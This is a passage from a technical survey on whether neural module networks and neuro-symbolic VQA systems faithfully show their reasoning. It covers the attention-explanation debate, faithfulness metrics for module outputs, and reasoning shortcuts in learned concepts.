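In another experiment, Bahdanau and colleagues let the network learn how much to rely on each layout. One variant learned a probability of 0.56 for the tree layout and averaged the answers from both layouts using their probabilities as weights, but got only 1.6 percent of the unfamiliar questions wrong. Displaying only the likelier layout would have left out the other, which had almost half the weight. Vani, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Iterated learning for emergent systematicity in VQA*, likewise found that layouts with the right structure do not appear on their own when a network learns layouts and modules together.

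*Probabilistic Neural-symbolic Models for Interpretable Visual Question Answering* (2019) tests its model differently, by giving it an image and an answer and having it generate programs that fit them. Switching the answer from "yes" to "no" changed the programs sensibly, though the results were less convincing for answers such as "small". This shows that the model has learned which programs go with which answers, but not that it produces its answers by running the displayed programs.

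### The dispute over attention

Most of a module trace consists of attention maps, and researchers were arguing about whether attention explains anything. In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) compared networks' attention with people's. They gave workers a blurred image, a question and its answer, and asked them to sharpen only the regions someone else would need to answer it. Other people answered 78.7 percent of the questions correctly from the partly sharpened images and 80.0 percent from the originals, so the chosen regions contained nearly everything needed.

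The attention maps of two networks had an average rank correlation of only about 0.25 with these human maps, while the human maps correlated at 0.62 with one another. A generic map of where people look when they have no question in mind matched the human maps better than the networks did, at 0.50, but mainly because it favours the centre of the picture. When Das and colleagues removed the human maps that also favoured the centre, the generic map's correlation fell to −0.06, and the best network map's was 0.11.

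These figures measure resemblance to people, not faithfulness. Das and colleagues also point out that many maps can be enough to answer the same question. For example, any region that includes the cat is enough to identify the animal.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, addressed faithfulness itself, using text classifiers. In these classifiers, a recurrent encoder reads the text in both directions and produces a list of numbers for each word. The classifier averages these lists, weighted by attention, and uses the result to make its prediction. Jain and Wallace argued that if the weights explain the prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

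Attention weights did not generally agree with gradients, and predictions did not generally depend on one particular set of weights. For film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients averaged 0.37, or about 0.65 with a simple encoder that processes each word separately. A search for weights as different as possible from the originals often found some that left the prediction almost unchanged. In one negative review, the original weights emphasise "waste" and the alternative weights emphasise "was", yet the score is 0.01 either way. A notable exception was detecting diabetes from hospital notes, where a few telling words determine the answer and moving attention away from them does change a positive prediction.

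Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each text while leaving the rest of the network fixed. Because the attention component learns together with the rest of the network, perhaps no trained network would produce those weights. It would also be surprising if only one combination of weights worked, since an average film review has 179 words, and so 179 weights to combine into one number.

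They therefore trained complete networks to match the original predictions while attending elsewhere. This worked, though the weights differed less than in the earlier search. They then used each set of weights to guide a simple model that processes each word on its own. On film reviews, the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. The original weights evidently carried information about which words matter that the alternatives lacked. In a simpler test, they trained networks with all weights fixed to be equal. On a news task this lowered the score only from 0.964 to 0.960, and they concluded that attention can't explain much where a network doesn't need it.

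The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation results convincing and confirmed that networks with very different attention can make the same predictions. Jain and Wallace conceded that their alternative weights might be unlikely and that a prediction might have several valid explanations. They disagree mainly about whether an explanation has to be the only faithful one. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argued that anyone who wants to know which inputs matter to a prediction should use methods built for that purpose rather than attention. A later survey, *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), judged that the debate was unlikely to end soon.

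### Accuracy gains from the wrong regions

A network that attends to the wrong places could be taught to attend to the right ones. Two methods, HINT and SCR, do something similar. They train the network so that its answers are more sensitive to regions that people have marked or described. They do this through gradients and do not set the attention weights directly. Researchers tested both on VQA-CP, a version of the VQA data in which common answers differ between training and testing, so that guessing from the wording fails.

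Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with the wrong regions:

| Regions used in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original network) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Relevant, from people | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random | 48.1% | 49.1% |

The gains were the same. Accuracy on the training questions dropped from 84.0 percent to between 70 and 76, which suggests that the extra training mostly weakened the network's tendency to guess. Shrestha and colleagues then got 48.9 percent without using any regions, by adding a penalty that pushed the scores of all answers towards zero on 1 percent of the data.

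Relevant regions did have some effect on which parts of the image the network relied on. By the researchers' measure, only 30 percent of HINT's correct answers and 20 percent of SCR's relied most on a relevant region, but both shares were higher than with the wrong regions.

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, defend the general approach. They argue that the image features these networks receive often lack the relevant object, so training and testing both use faulty data, and that the methods can be much more effective when this is corrected. Such training may therefore still be useful, but that remains an open question. Their argument doesn't show that higher accuracy means attention is better placed, and anyone who trains a `find` module on labelled objects should also try training it with scrambled labels.

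### Objections that apply to modules

This dispute also applies to modules that have to use their attention maps, as most of those in TbD-net do. The classifiers of Jain and Wallace had to use their attention too, since every word reached the prediction through the weighted average. The weights were still a poor guide to which words mattered, because the encoder had already mixed the words together, so the numbers for "was" could include the effect of "waste".

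This objection applies fully to the words Stack-NMN highlights. They come from the same kind of two-way recurrent encoder, so when the display highlights "blue", the module may also be receiving information about "cube". In the network of Subramanian and colleagues, the encoder also mixes the words with the image. TbD-net avoids the problem with words because its modules receive none. The objection applies less to image maps, because image features mix mainly with their neighbours.

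The requirement that different attention should produce a different answer is harder to apply to modules. A `count` module that works as named returns 2 for any map that marks two objects, so moving the attention from two cylinders to two spheres should not change the answer. A fair intervention on a module therefore needs a specific prediction, such as the fall from 2 to 1 in the erased-cylinder test for TbD-net. Such a prediction also makes the test stricter, since a change to any other number would count as a failure.

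Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to altered weights also applies to these interventions. A hand-drawn map may be unlike any the next module received in training, so a strange answer would reveal little about how the module normally behaves. It would be safer to use a map that the network produced for another question about the same image. Wiegreffe and Pinter's equal-weights test can be applied directly, because if a network trained with uniform maps does just as well, the maps were unnecessary.

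Modules make the comparison with human attention easier. Das and colleagues had no single correct map to compare against, because people can answer a question by looking at many different regions. A module named `find[dogs]` has a definite standard to meet, since its map should cover every dog in the image, even those nobody would need to look at to answer the question.

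## Checking module outputs against human annotation, 2020

Subramanian and colleagues had people mark the correct output of each step, for photographs and for written passages, to check whether modules do what their names suggest. They noted that researchers had until then mostly judged the intermediate outputs of module networks by looking at a few examples.

### The networks and the annotations

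The visual network judges whether NLVR2 sentences are true of pairs of photographs. Most of its capacity is in LXMERT, a large pretrained network that processes the sentence and the detector's boxes together and returns 768 numbers for every word and every box. The modules on top of it are tiny. `find` scores each box with a single weighted sum:

score = w · [x; v] + b

Here x is the list of numbers for the module's word, v is the list for the box, [x; v] is the two lists joined end to end, and w and b are learned. Because the module itself is so simple, much of the processing has to happen in LXMERT, before any module runs.

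Four other modules can learn: `filter`, `count`, `with-relation`, which keeps the objects that stand in some relation to others, and `relocate`, which moves from one object to a related one, such as from a dog to its tongue. The remaining steps are fixed formulas. For example, the probability that two counts a and b are equal is

Pr(a = b) = Σₖ Pr(a = k) × Pr(b = k)

The network also received the correct program for every sentence, including the words each module should attend to, so a parsing error could not cause a bad output. Crowd workers had already broken the sentences into steps for another dataset, and Subramanian and colleagues automatically converted those steps into 26,311 programs for training and 5,772 for development. A few programs were clumsy, such as the one for "the right image contains a brown dog with its tongue extended", which looks for the brown dog twice. Experts then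 drew the correct boxes for every `find`, `filter`, `with-relation` and `relocate` step in 536 of the development examples.

The text network answers questions from DROP, a dataset of passages, many about American football games, and questions that require counting, sorting or arithmetic. Its modules assign a probability to each word of the passage instead of to each box, so `find[touchdown]` should spread its probability over every mention of a touchdown. The annotations for this network cover 215 questions. The text network normally predicts its own programs, but it received correct ones for this test.

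### Scoring a module's boxes

The detector's boxes never match hand-drawn ones exactly, so the metric counts two boxes as the same if the area they share is more than half of the total area they cover. For example, two boxes of equal size match if one is shifted sideways by less than a third of its width. A module selects a box if it gives the box a probability above 0.5.

Precision is the share of selected boxes that match an annotated box, and recall is the share of annotated boxes that match a selected one. The F1 score combines them:

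F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the black-dogs example, an annotator would draw three boxes for `find[dogs]`. The collapsed network's `find` selects only the two black dogs. Both are correct, so precision is 1. It misses the brown dog, so recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8. The metric also gives each example an overall score that combines all of its steps.

| Network | find[dogs] | filter[black] | Both steps |
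|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Collapsed | 0.8 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Bypassing | 0.4 | 0 | 0.25 |

The collapsed network's `filter` gets a perfect score even though it only copies its input. The fault shows up in the score for `find`, so a reader has to look at both steps to notice it.

### Good answers from the wrong boxes

The network with the most flexible counter, called Layer-count, classified 71.2 percent of the sentences correctly, only 0.5 percentage points below LXMERT without any modules. But Layer-count's average F1 for faithfulness was 0.11. The highest possible score was 0.89, because the detector sometimes proposes no box that fits the annotated object.

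Layer-count's average precision and average recall were both 0.39, but its F1 was only 0.11. This is possible because Subramanian and colleagues calculated all three for each example and then averaged them. F1 is low whenever either precision or recall is low, so the modules must have had good precision on some examples and good recall on others, but seldom both on the same example. An appendix instead pools the boxes from all examples, which gives Layer-count a precision of 0.069, meaning that about 7 of every 100 boxes its modules selected were right.

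The counter is one cause. Layer-count multiplies each box's features by its probability, adds them up and passes the total through two small networks:

count = FF₁(LayerNorm(FF₂(Σ pᵢvᵢ)))

Here pᵢ is the probability of box i, vᵢ is its list of features, FF₁ and FF₂ are the small networks, and LayerNorm rescales the numbers between them. When an answer is wrong, training can adjust FF₁ and FF₂ and leave `find` unchanged. The features make this easier because LXMERT has already combined information from the boxes and the sentence in them.

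Merged steps are another cause. In one of the paper's examples, the sentence is "All the dogs are black" and the photograph shows two dogs, only one of which is black. The program counts the dogs, counts the black dogs and checks whether the two numbers are equal. The network's `find` missed the dog that isn't black, yet the network correctly answered "false". If the later steps had done what they are named for, both counts would have been 1 and the answer would have been "true". So at least one later step must also have gone wrong, in a way that cancelled the first mistake.

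The numbers that represent a word can also include information about other words in the sentence. In another example, `find[llamas]` selected none of the llamas in the picture. The sentence also contained "eating", which LXMERT can encode in the numbers for "llamas". Subramanian and colleagues suggest that the module was in effect searching for llamas that were eating, and there were none.

### Four repairs

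Sum-count replaces the flexible counter with plain addition:

count = Σ pᵢ

The count module that adds up box probabilities has no access to the image features. If a count is too low, training can raise it only by raising the probabilities, so the correction applies directly to `find` and `filter`. But addition is a crude way to count. Twenty boxes with a probability of 0.05 each add up to one object that isn't there, and a dog with two overlapping boxes counts twice. `find` could avoid the double count by giving each of the two boxes 0.5, but then neither would be above the metric's threshold, and the dog would count as missed.

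Graph-count handles overlapping boxes by treating the boxes as points in a graph and learning to group those that overlap. It also learns to ignore boxes with low probabilities. It has fewer than 300 learned parameters and, like Sum-count, does not receive the image features.

To keep each word's representation from including information about the rest of the sentence, the researchers blanked out every word a module wasn't meant to attend to before running LXMERT. For the phrase "red car", `find[car]` then receives "car" without any information about "red". With this change, the network selected the llamas.

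The last repair is pretraining on GQA with labels for the steps. GQA questions such as "Are there any red cars?" come with programs, and their photographs have annotated objects. A proposed box was labeled positive if its overlap score with the right object was above 0.75 and negative if the score was below 0.25. Boxes in between had no label. The extra loss was −log p for a positive box and −log(1 − p) for a negative one, where p is the probability that `find` or `filter` gave the box. Training on NLVR2 still used only the final answers.

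| Network | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Pooled F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-count | 71.2% | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Sum-count | 68.4% | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Graph-count | 69.6% | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Graph-count, isolated words | 67.3% | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Graph-count, pretraining | 69.6% | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Graph-count, both | 68.7% | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
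| Highest possible | | 1 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.77 |

Changing the counter more than doubled the F1 score but lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 2.8 points. Pretraining did not lower accuracy. Isolating the words lowered it by 2.3 points on its own but by only 0.9 with pretraining. Together, the two changes raised F1 by 0.19, more than the sum of their separate gains (0.05 and 0.08). Perhaps the labels train `find` to recognize a dog, and isolating the words prevents it from also using the word "black".

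The final network is 2.5 points less accurate than Layer-count, a drop Subramanian and colleagues reasonably call minimal. But its score of 0.47 is only about half the maximum, even with correct programs and pretraining labels. The main score for `relocate` fell from 0.27 with Layer-count to 0.21.

How accurate the boxes appear also depends on the scoring method. In one variant, a selected box counts against precision only if it doesn't touch an annotated box. This raises the final network's precision from 0.42 to 0.71, so about half of its apparent mistakes were boxes that touched the right object but fitted it badly. Its F1 becomes 0.62, and Layer-count's becomes 0.25. A third variant averages over individual steps and gives F1 scores of 0.55 for the final network and 0.39 for Layer-count, a much smaller gap. The final network comes first and Layer-count last under every scoring method,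 so their ranking is more reliable than any single score.

### The same test on text

For DROP, the score is a sum over the passages of text that a module should have selected, called spans:

I = −Σᵢ log(probability the module gives to span i)

Lower scores are better. Suppose a report mentions three field goals. If `find[field goal]` gives each a probability of one third, the score is 3 × 1.10, or 3.3. If it gives 0.98 to the longest and 0.01 to each of the others, the score is 9.2. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, 3.3 is the best possible score here, and the best possible score rises with the number of spans. An average score therefore has no fixed ideal and is useful mainly for comparing networks.

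| Text network | Answer F1 | Faithfulness (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No programs in training, with `extract-answer` | 63.5 | 9.5 |
| No programs in training, without `extract-answer` | 60.8 | 6.9 |
| Programs in training | 65.3 | 11.2 |
| Programs, no sorting or comparison modules | 63.8 | 8.4 |
| Programs and labels for some outputs | 65.7 | 6.5 |

Adding `extract-answer`, which skips the other modules, raised the answer score by 2.7 points but made those modules less faithful. Whenever the parser selects `extract-answer`, the other modules are not trained on that question, and the underlying language network learns to do the reasoning internally.

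Training modules on labelled outputs worked better on text than on photographs. The researchers used simple rules to guess which numbers and dates `find-num` and `find-date` should return, and trained those two modules on the guesses. The plain `find` module also improved, from 13.7 to 7.6 (lower is better), although it had no labels. The answers became slightly more accurate.

They also removed the modules for sorting and comparing. Without them, `find[touchdown]` has to pick out the longest touchdown itself, because no later step can. They describe the resulting score of 8.4 as a deterioration. It is worse than the 6.5 of the network with output labels but better than the 11.2 of the network without output labels, so the conclusion depends on which network is the right comparison.

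Training with correct programs for some of the questions gave better answers but the least faithful modules in the table (11.2). This fits the conjecture from the Stack-NMN study that a network trained on expert layouts may display a sensible program without solving the problem that way.

### Do faithful modules generalise better?

If each module has learned its own operation, the network should handle new combinations of modules. Subramanian and colleagues tested this on NLVR2 in three experiments, each of which left one kind of program out of training and then tested on it. The programs left out were those of length greater than 7, those with more than one `filter`, and those that combined `filter` and `with-relation`. The more faithful networks did no better, and Layer-count, the least faithful, tended to do best.

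The result on DROP was the opposite. The training questions involved maximums and "greater than", and the test questions involved minimums and "less than". With labels for module outputs, answer F1 on the test questions rose from 32.3 to 78.3.

The two results conflict less than they appear to. On DROP, a `find` module that has learned to go straight to the longest touchdown cannot help a program that needs the shortest, so the shortcut itself causes the failure. On NLVR2, Layer-count can get much of its answer from LXMERT's features, which do not depend on the program, so a new arrangement of modules may have little effect on it. The most faithful network in the NLVR2 tests reached only half the possible faithfulness score, so nobody has tested what a fully faithful network would do there. The DROP result has a weakness too, because the labels taught the network to locate numbers and dates,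 which could have helped by itself.

Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Paired Examples as Indirect Supervision in Latent Decision Models*, avoided that problem and reused the DROP annotations to score their modules. They looked for questions about the same passage that share a step. "What was the shortest field goal?" and "How many field goals were scored?" both begin with `find[field goals]`, so the output of that step should be the same for both. They added a penalty for any difference:

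penalty = KL(a ‖ b) + KL(b ‖ a)

Here a and b are the two outputs, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. Training pushes the two outputs to agree, without using the correct output. The researchers found some pairs in the dataset, made others from templates ("What were the field goals?") and generated the rest with a language model. The questions from templates and the language model don't need answers.

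The faithfulness score fell from 46.3 to 13.0 (their selection of questions differs from the earlier one, so these numbers don't compare with the 11.2 and 6.5 above). Answer F1 rose from 70.3 to 73.5, slightly above the 72.8 of a comparable network without modules. A smaller experiment shows how the improvement came about:

| Questions paired in training | Minimum and maximum, F1 | Counting, F1 | Faithfulness (lower is better) |
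|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1 | 36.2 | 110.4 |
| Maximum and minimum | 85.5 | 39.7 | 56.5 |
| Maximum and counting | 81.4 | 43.0 | 99.2 |
| All three | 85.4 | 58.8 | 25.9 |

Without pairs, `find` returned only the longest field goal when the question contained "longest" and only the shortest when it contained "shortest". It could do this because the numbers for "field goal" also encoded the rest of the question, as with the llamas. Pairing maximum questions with counting questions barely helped, since `find` could avoid the penalty by returning the longest field goal for both. Pairing maximum with minimum questions prevents this, but a module that returned just the longest and the shortest would still pass. With counting questions added, only the full set of field goals gives the right answer to all three kinds.

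Gupta and colleagues then tested kinds of programs that had not appeared in training. With correct programs supplied, F1 rose from 42.1 to 54.7 on complex arithmetic, and from 59.7 to 71.5 on questions that filter before taking a maximum or minimum. This is better evidence that faithful modules generalise, because the training included no labels for module outputs. It is not conclusive, because the paired network was also trained on thousands of extra questions.

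Outside module networks, the evidence is also mixed. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) reports no consistent relationship between faithfulness and accuracy in models that reason with images and text. *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models* (Rahman et al., 2026) reports a positive relationship between faithfulness and performance on unfamiliar data.

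### Correct outputs and outputs that matter

Module-wise faithfulness measures whether modules do what their names describe, but not whether the network's answer depends on their outputs. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), a study of robot-control models, makes a similar distinction between behavioural faithfulness, which can be assessed from traces alone, and mechanistic faithfulness, which requires interventions to show that the trace has a causal role in producing the output. The scores above measure behavioural faithfulness in this sense.

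The metric can therefore go wrong in two ways. The first is that it can give a low score to a trace that accurately shows how the network reached its answer. The average score for `find[dogs]` was 0.71, but scores for rarer objects were much lower: 0.29 for barbells, 0.22 for rolls of toilet paper and 0.05 for safety pins. Suppose an image contains a safety pin that the network can't recognise, so `find` selects nothing and the network answers that there are no safety pins. The metric gives this trace 0, even though it shows exactly why the answer is wrong, which an engineer would want to know.

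The size and shape of the regions also lower the scores. The annotated boxes for `relocate` cover 7 percent of the image on average, compared with 19 percent for `find`, and small boxes are harder to match. Water and grass are hard to put a box around.

A trace can also score well on the metric when it has nothing to do with the answer, as in the earlier example of a bypassing network that an engineer trains until its boxes are perfect. For a related reason, Jacovi and Goldberg advise against evaluating faithfulness with human labels, which describe what a model should do. An explanation has to describe what the model did, including when it was wrong. Subramanian and colleagues cite Jacovi and Goldberg's paper in support of their own work because it recommends measuring faithfulness as a matter of degree.

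The metric has a good defence, though, at least for the most important result. All of the visual networks use the same detector and the same pretrained LXMERT. If Layer-count's bad boxes were errors in perception, it should have been less accurate than the final network, which locates objects much better, but it was more accurate. Its low score and high accuracy together are strong evidence that the information behind its answers reached them by a route that the boxes don't show.

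The design of the repaired networks also answers much of the objection that later steps may not use a module's output. Sum-count and Graph-count receive no information about the photographs except the boxes and their probabilities, and every later step is a fixed formula, so the answer has to depend on the output of the last `find` or `filter`. Labels alone could have produced correct boxes that the network didn't use, but Subramanian and colleagues added them to a network whose counter already had no access to the image features.

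Even then, the threshold of 0.5 leaves out low probabilities that the counter still adds up. If `find` gives two dogs a probability of 1 and ten patches of background 0.1 each, its F1 is perfect, but Sum-count returns 3. A direct test would be to replace the output of `find` with the annotated boxes in those 536 examples and see whether the answers change as expected from the program. Reporting the scores separately for right and wrong answers would also help, since wrong boxes are much more suspicious when the answer is right.

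### A network whose steps never see the whole question

In both the llama and field goal examples, a module receives information about words it isn't supposed to use. Bogin, Subramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Latent Compositional Representations Improve Systematic Generalization in Grounded Question Answering*, built a network in which this can't happen until the last steps. The network parses the question as it goes, working up from single words to longer phrases. It doesn't learn from programs and has no separate parser that turns the question into one. For each phrase, it computes a list of numbers that represents the meaning and, for each object in the image, the probability that the phrase refers to it. Neither depends on words outside the phrase, so "red cube" has the same meaning whatever the rest of the question contains.

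A phrase can split in several places, and the network averages over all of them:

h = Σₖ αₖhₖ

Here hₖ is the meaning that results from splitting the phrase after word k, and αₖ is the learned probability of that split. The set of objects is a similar weighted average of the outputs of four modules. The first keeps the objects from one half of the phrase, the second finds objects in both sets by taking the smaller of each object's two probabilities, and the third finds objects in either set by taking the larger. The fourth is a general visual module that handles everything else, such as "left of".

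The network scored 99.1 percent on CLEVR, about the same as earlier networks. On CLOSURE, a set of questions that combines CLEVR's phrases in new ways, it scored 96.1 percent, compared with 72.4 percent for MAC and 94.4 percent for a module network that received the correct program at test time. When Bogin and colleagues let each word carry information about the whole question, accuracy hardly changed on CLEVR but fell to 87.5 percent on CLOSURE. The size of the drop is uncertain because that version varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 12 points.

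The intermediate outputs were also good, with an average F1 of 95.9 on CLEVR and 94.7 on CLOSURE for the objects the network matched to phrases that must appear in any valid analysis, such as "the shiny tiny sphere". These scores cover only the phrases the network picked out, a little over 80 percent of those expected. CLEVR's clean rendered objects are also much easier to find than a safety pin in a photograph, so the scores don't show that the method would have beaten 0.47 on NLVR2.

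Twenty people also took a version of the prediction test from the Stack-NMN study. They saw a question, an image and the correct answer, and predicted whether the network would answer correctly. On CLOSURE, people who also saw the network's tree of phrases and objects were right 82.5 percent of the time, compared with 58.1 percent for people who didn't. On questions that people had written about CLEVR images, the figures were 77.5 and 52.3 percent. On CLEVR itself, the tree made almost no difference (62.5 and 61.4 percent), because most of the network's mistakes happened inside the visual module, where the tree can't show them.

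These gains are much larger than those Stack-NMN's traces produced, but they don't establish faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would soon learn to predict its mistakes well, although the highlights have nothing to do with how it reaches its answers.

The network of Bogin and colleagues also has a bypass path, because its final classifier receives the features of the selected objects together with the numbers that represent the meaning of the whole question. They acknowledge that the model can "fall back" on this flexible last step and still answer correctly when the displayed objects don't represent the reasoning. They give an example of this with a question whose wording doesn't spell out the reasoning steps. The displayed tree also simplifies what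 the network does, since it shows only the most likely split at each point. Of 25 mistakes they examined on CLOSURE, 9 occurred because the network had spread its weight over more than one tree.

### Module networks since 2021

Few later module networks have had their outputs measured this carefully. Aissa, Ferecatu and Crucianu (2023), in *Multimodal Representations for Teacher-Guided Compositional Visual Reasoning*, trained one on GQA. Early in training, each module often received the correct output of the previous step instead of the predicted one, and each module had its own loss for departing from its expected output. Accuracy was 63.2 percent with both methods, 53.6 percent with only the correct inputs and 56.3 percent with only the losses. This training should have made the modules more faithful, but Aissa and colleagues judged the intermediate outputs by looking at three example questions.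 Their network also takes its word and box features from LXMERT, which has processed the whole question. This added about 12 points of accuracy over separate language and image features, but the same arrangement caused the error in `find[llamas]`.

Later work on DROP focused more on improving answers. *Improving Numerical Reasoning Skills in the Modular Approach for Complex Question Answering* (2021) raised F1 by 3.0 points, partly by giving the modules access to the question rather than isolating each module's words. In *Teaching Neural Module Networks to Do Arithmetic* (2022), Chen, Guo and colleagues added modules for addition and subtraction and reported a 17.7 percent improvement in F1 on part of the dataset.

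Broader research on modular networks supports the finding that separate parts do not automatically take on separate jobs. *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (2022) compared about 20,000 small models and found that modular systems trained end to end specialise poorly, although systems given the right specialisation do clearly better, especially when a task involves many rules. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) found that two sub-networks may need to be almost disconnected before they specialise, and that moderately separated ones can show almost no specialisation. Modules that all draw on one large pretrained encoder are far from disconnected.

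Researchers still disagree about whether module networks are transparent. The survey *Explain Before You Answer* (2025) says that intermediate outputs such as boxes "expose the model's decision path", while *Visual Set Program Synthesizer* (2026) says that neural modules combine in an opaque way and presents generated programs as the transparent alternative. *ViperGPT* (2023) cited the 2020 results as a reason to stop training modules together and to run ordinary code with pretrained vision models instead.

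Labels for intermediate steps are still useful where they exist. *Distilling Neuro-Symbolic Programs into 3D Multi-modal LLMs* (2026) trains a language model on programs for questions about three-dimensional scenes, with a verified output for every step. These outputs come from annotated scenes with synthetic questions. More complex instructions about real scenes have no such labels, so the method switches to reinforcement learning.

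## Why correct answers do not fix what the concepts mean

In many of the failures that Subramanian and colleagues measured in 2020, one learned step did work meant for another. Fixed code can't take on extra work this way, and two systems used it for every step after recognition. In NS-VQA (2018), one network turns the picture into a table with a row for each object and columns for shape, size, material, colour and position. A second network turns the question into a program, which ordinary code runs on the table. To answer "How many red things are there?", the code selects the rows whose colour is "red" and counts them. The neuro-symbolic concept learner (2019) is similar, but it gives each object a probability of being red, of being metal and so on, and combines these probabilities with fixed formulas.

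This design is about as transparent as a visual question-answering system can be. The code receives only the program and the table, so nothing else can affect the answer. Anyone can rerun the program by hand and get the same answer, and changing one object from "red" to "blue" always lowers the count of red things by 1. The design therefore settles the dependence question and the program question.

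Correct answers do not show that "red" means red. The code uses "red" only as a symbol, and the answers would be the same if every "red" in the table and the program were replaced with "property 7". Whether the objects with that symbol are red depends on how the recognition network learned. NS-VQA's network learned from scenes with labelled properties, but the concept learner learned its concepts only from questions and answers.

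Researchers call systems that combine learned networks with explicit rules neuro-symbolic, and they call the named properties concepts. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, compare four families of such systems. In all four, if the network is certain about every concept, the answer agrees with the rules. When it is uncertain, the probabilistic kind adds up every combination of concepts that implies the answer:

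p(answer) = Σ p(combination), over all combinations that imply the answer

Suppose the network gives an object a 40 percent chance of being only red, 35 percent of being only metal, and 25 percent of being neither. The probability that the answer to "Is it red or metal?" is "yes" is then 75 percent. Showing only the most likely combination, "red, not metal", would leave out nearly half of that probability.

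One of the four families, Semantic Loss, offers a weaker guarantee. It uses the rules only as a penalty during training. Afterwards, the network outputs concepts and answers in parallel, so a wrong concept need not affect the answer.

### The pedestrian and the red light

In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) call the remaining problem a reasoning shortcut. They define it as a set of learned concepts that fits the training answers as well as possible but differs from the true concepts.

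Their main example is a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Suppose its network outputs "red light" whenever either is present. The car then stops every time it should, even if the training scenes include every possible combination of pedestrians and lights. But when it stops for a pedestrian on a road without traffic lights, its trace shows a red light. The error becomes dangerous if an engineer reuses the network in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency, because the ambulance would classify a pedestrian as a red light and drive on.

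This trace does well on all the tests described earlier except naming. If someone deletes "red light" from it, the car goes, as the rule requires. Intervening on the concepts can't reveal the fault, because the fault is in how the model maps the picture to those concepts.

The researchers also looked for shortcuts in BDD-OIA, a dataset of real driving scenes with 21 yes-or-no concepts and four possible actions. They used DeepProbLog, a probabilistic system that guarantees compliance with the rules. When trained on actions alone, it had F1 scores of 71.4 out of 100 for actions and 39.4 for concepts. Adding concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5, so hard pictures alone don't explain the low score. For some actions, the network trained without concept labels had mapped all situations to a single combination of concepts. Adding the labels also lowered the action score to 68.2, so ordinary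 tuning for accuracy would have favoured the network with the worse concepts.

### Counting the mappings for "red or metal"

A network can answer every training question correctly even if the properties it predicts are wrong. Suppose it predicts two properties of an object, red and metal, and its only training question is "Is it red or metal?" Fixed code combines the two predictions with "or". Objects come in four kinds, since each is either red or not and either metal or not. The network can report any of these four combinations for each kind, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 possible mappings from true to predicted properties.

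For an object that is neither red nor metal, the correct answer is "no", and the network can give it only by reporting "neither". For each of the other three kinds of object, the correct answer is "yes", and the network can give it by reporting "only red", "only metal" or "both". The table shows how many reports keep every answer correct as training adds more questions.

| True object | "Red or metal?" | Adding "Is it red?" | Adding "Is it metal?" |
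|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only red | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Only metal | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Mappings in total | 27 | 4 | 1 |

Of the 27 mappings, 26 are shortcuts. One swaps the two properties. Another labels anything that is red or metal as "only red", the same mistake as the car that labels a pedestrian as a red light. Once training includes "Is it red?", the network has to get red right and recognise metal in objects that aren't red. For red objects, however, the answer to "red or metal" is "yes" either way, so "metal" can be right, reversed, always present or always absent. These are the four remaining mappings, and only a direct question about metal removes the three that are shortcuts.

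Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, give the general formula. If n combinations of concepts lead to the same answer, each of them can map to any of the n, so that answer contributes nⁿ mappings. The total is the product over all answers:

number of mappings = Π nₐ^nₐ

Here nₐ is the number of combinations that lead to answer a. For "red or metal", the count is 1¹ × 3³ = 27. It rises to 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 if the question is whether an odd number of three properties is present, because four combinations lead to each answer. When the researchers trained a network on that task without concept labels, it learned a shortcut.

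The count is 1 only if every answer corresponds to exactly one combination. Otherwise the concepts are not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data would not determine them. More examples can usually correct an ordinary training error, but here the right network and the wrong one give the same answer to every example, so accuracy can't distinguish them.

The formula counts only deterministic mappings that treat all objects of one kind alike. A network can also blend mappings. For instance, it can report "only red" and "only metal" with equal probability and still answer "yes". So if two mappings fit, infinitely many blends do too. But for probabilistic systems that meet the theory's assumptions, Marconato and colleagues report that if only one mapping fits, any network that fits the answers perfectly has learned the right concepts.

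### Ways to narrow the choice

As the table shows, more varied questions are the most natural remedy. They also help explain how a system like the concept learner can acquire sensible concepts without labels. CLEVR includes questions such as "What colour is the sphere?", and the answer "red" is almost a label for the sphere's colour.

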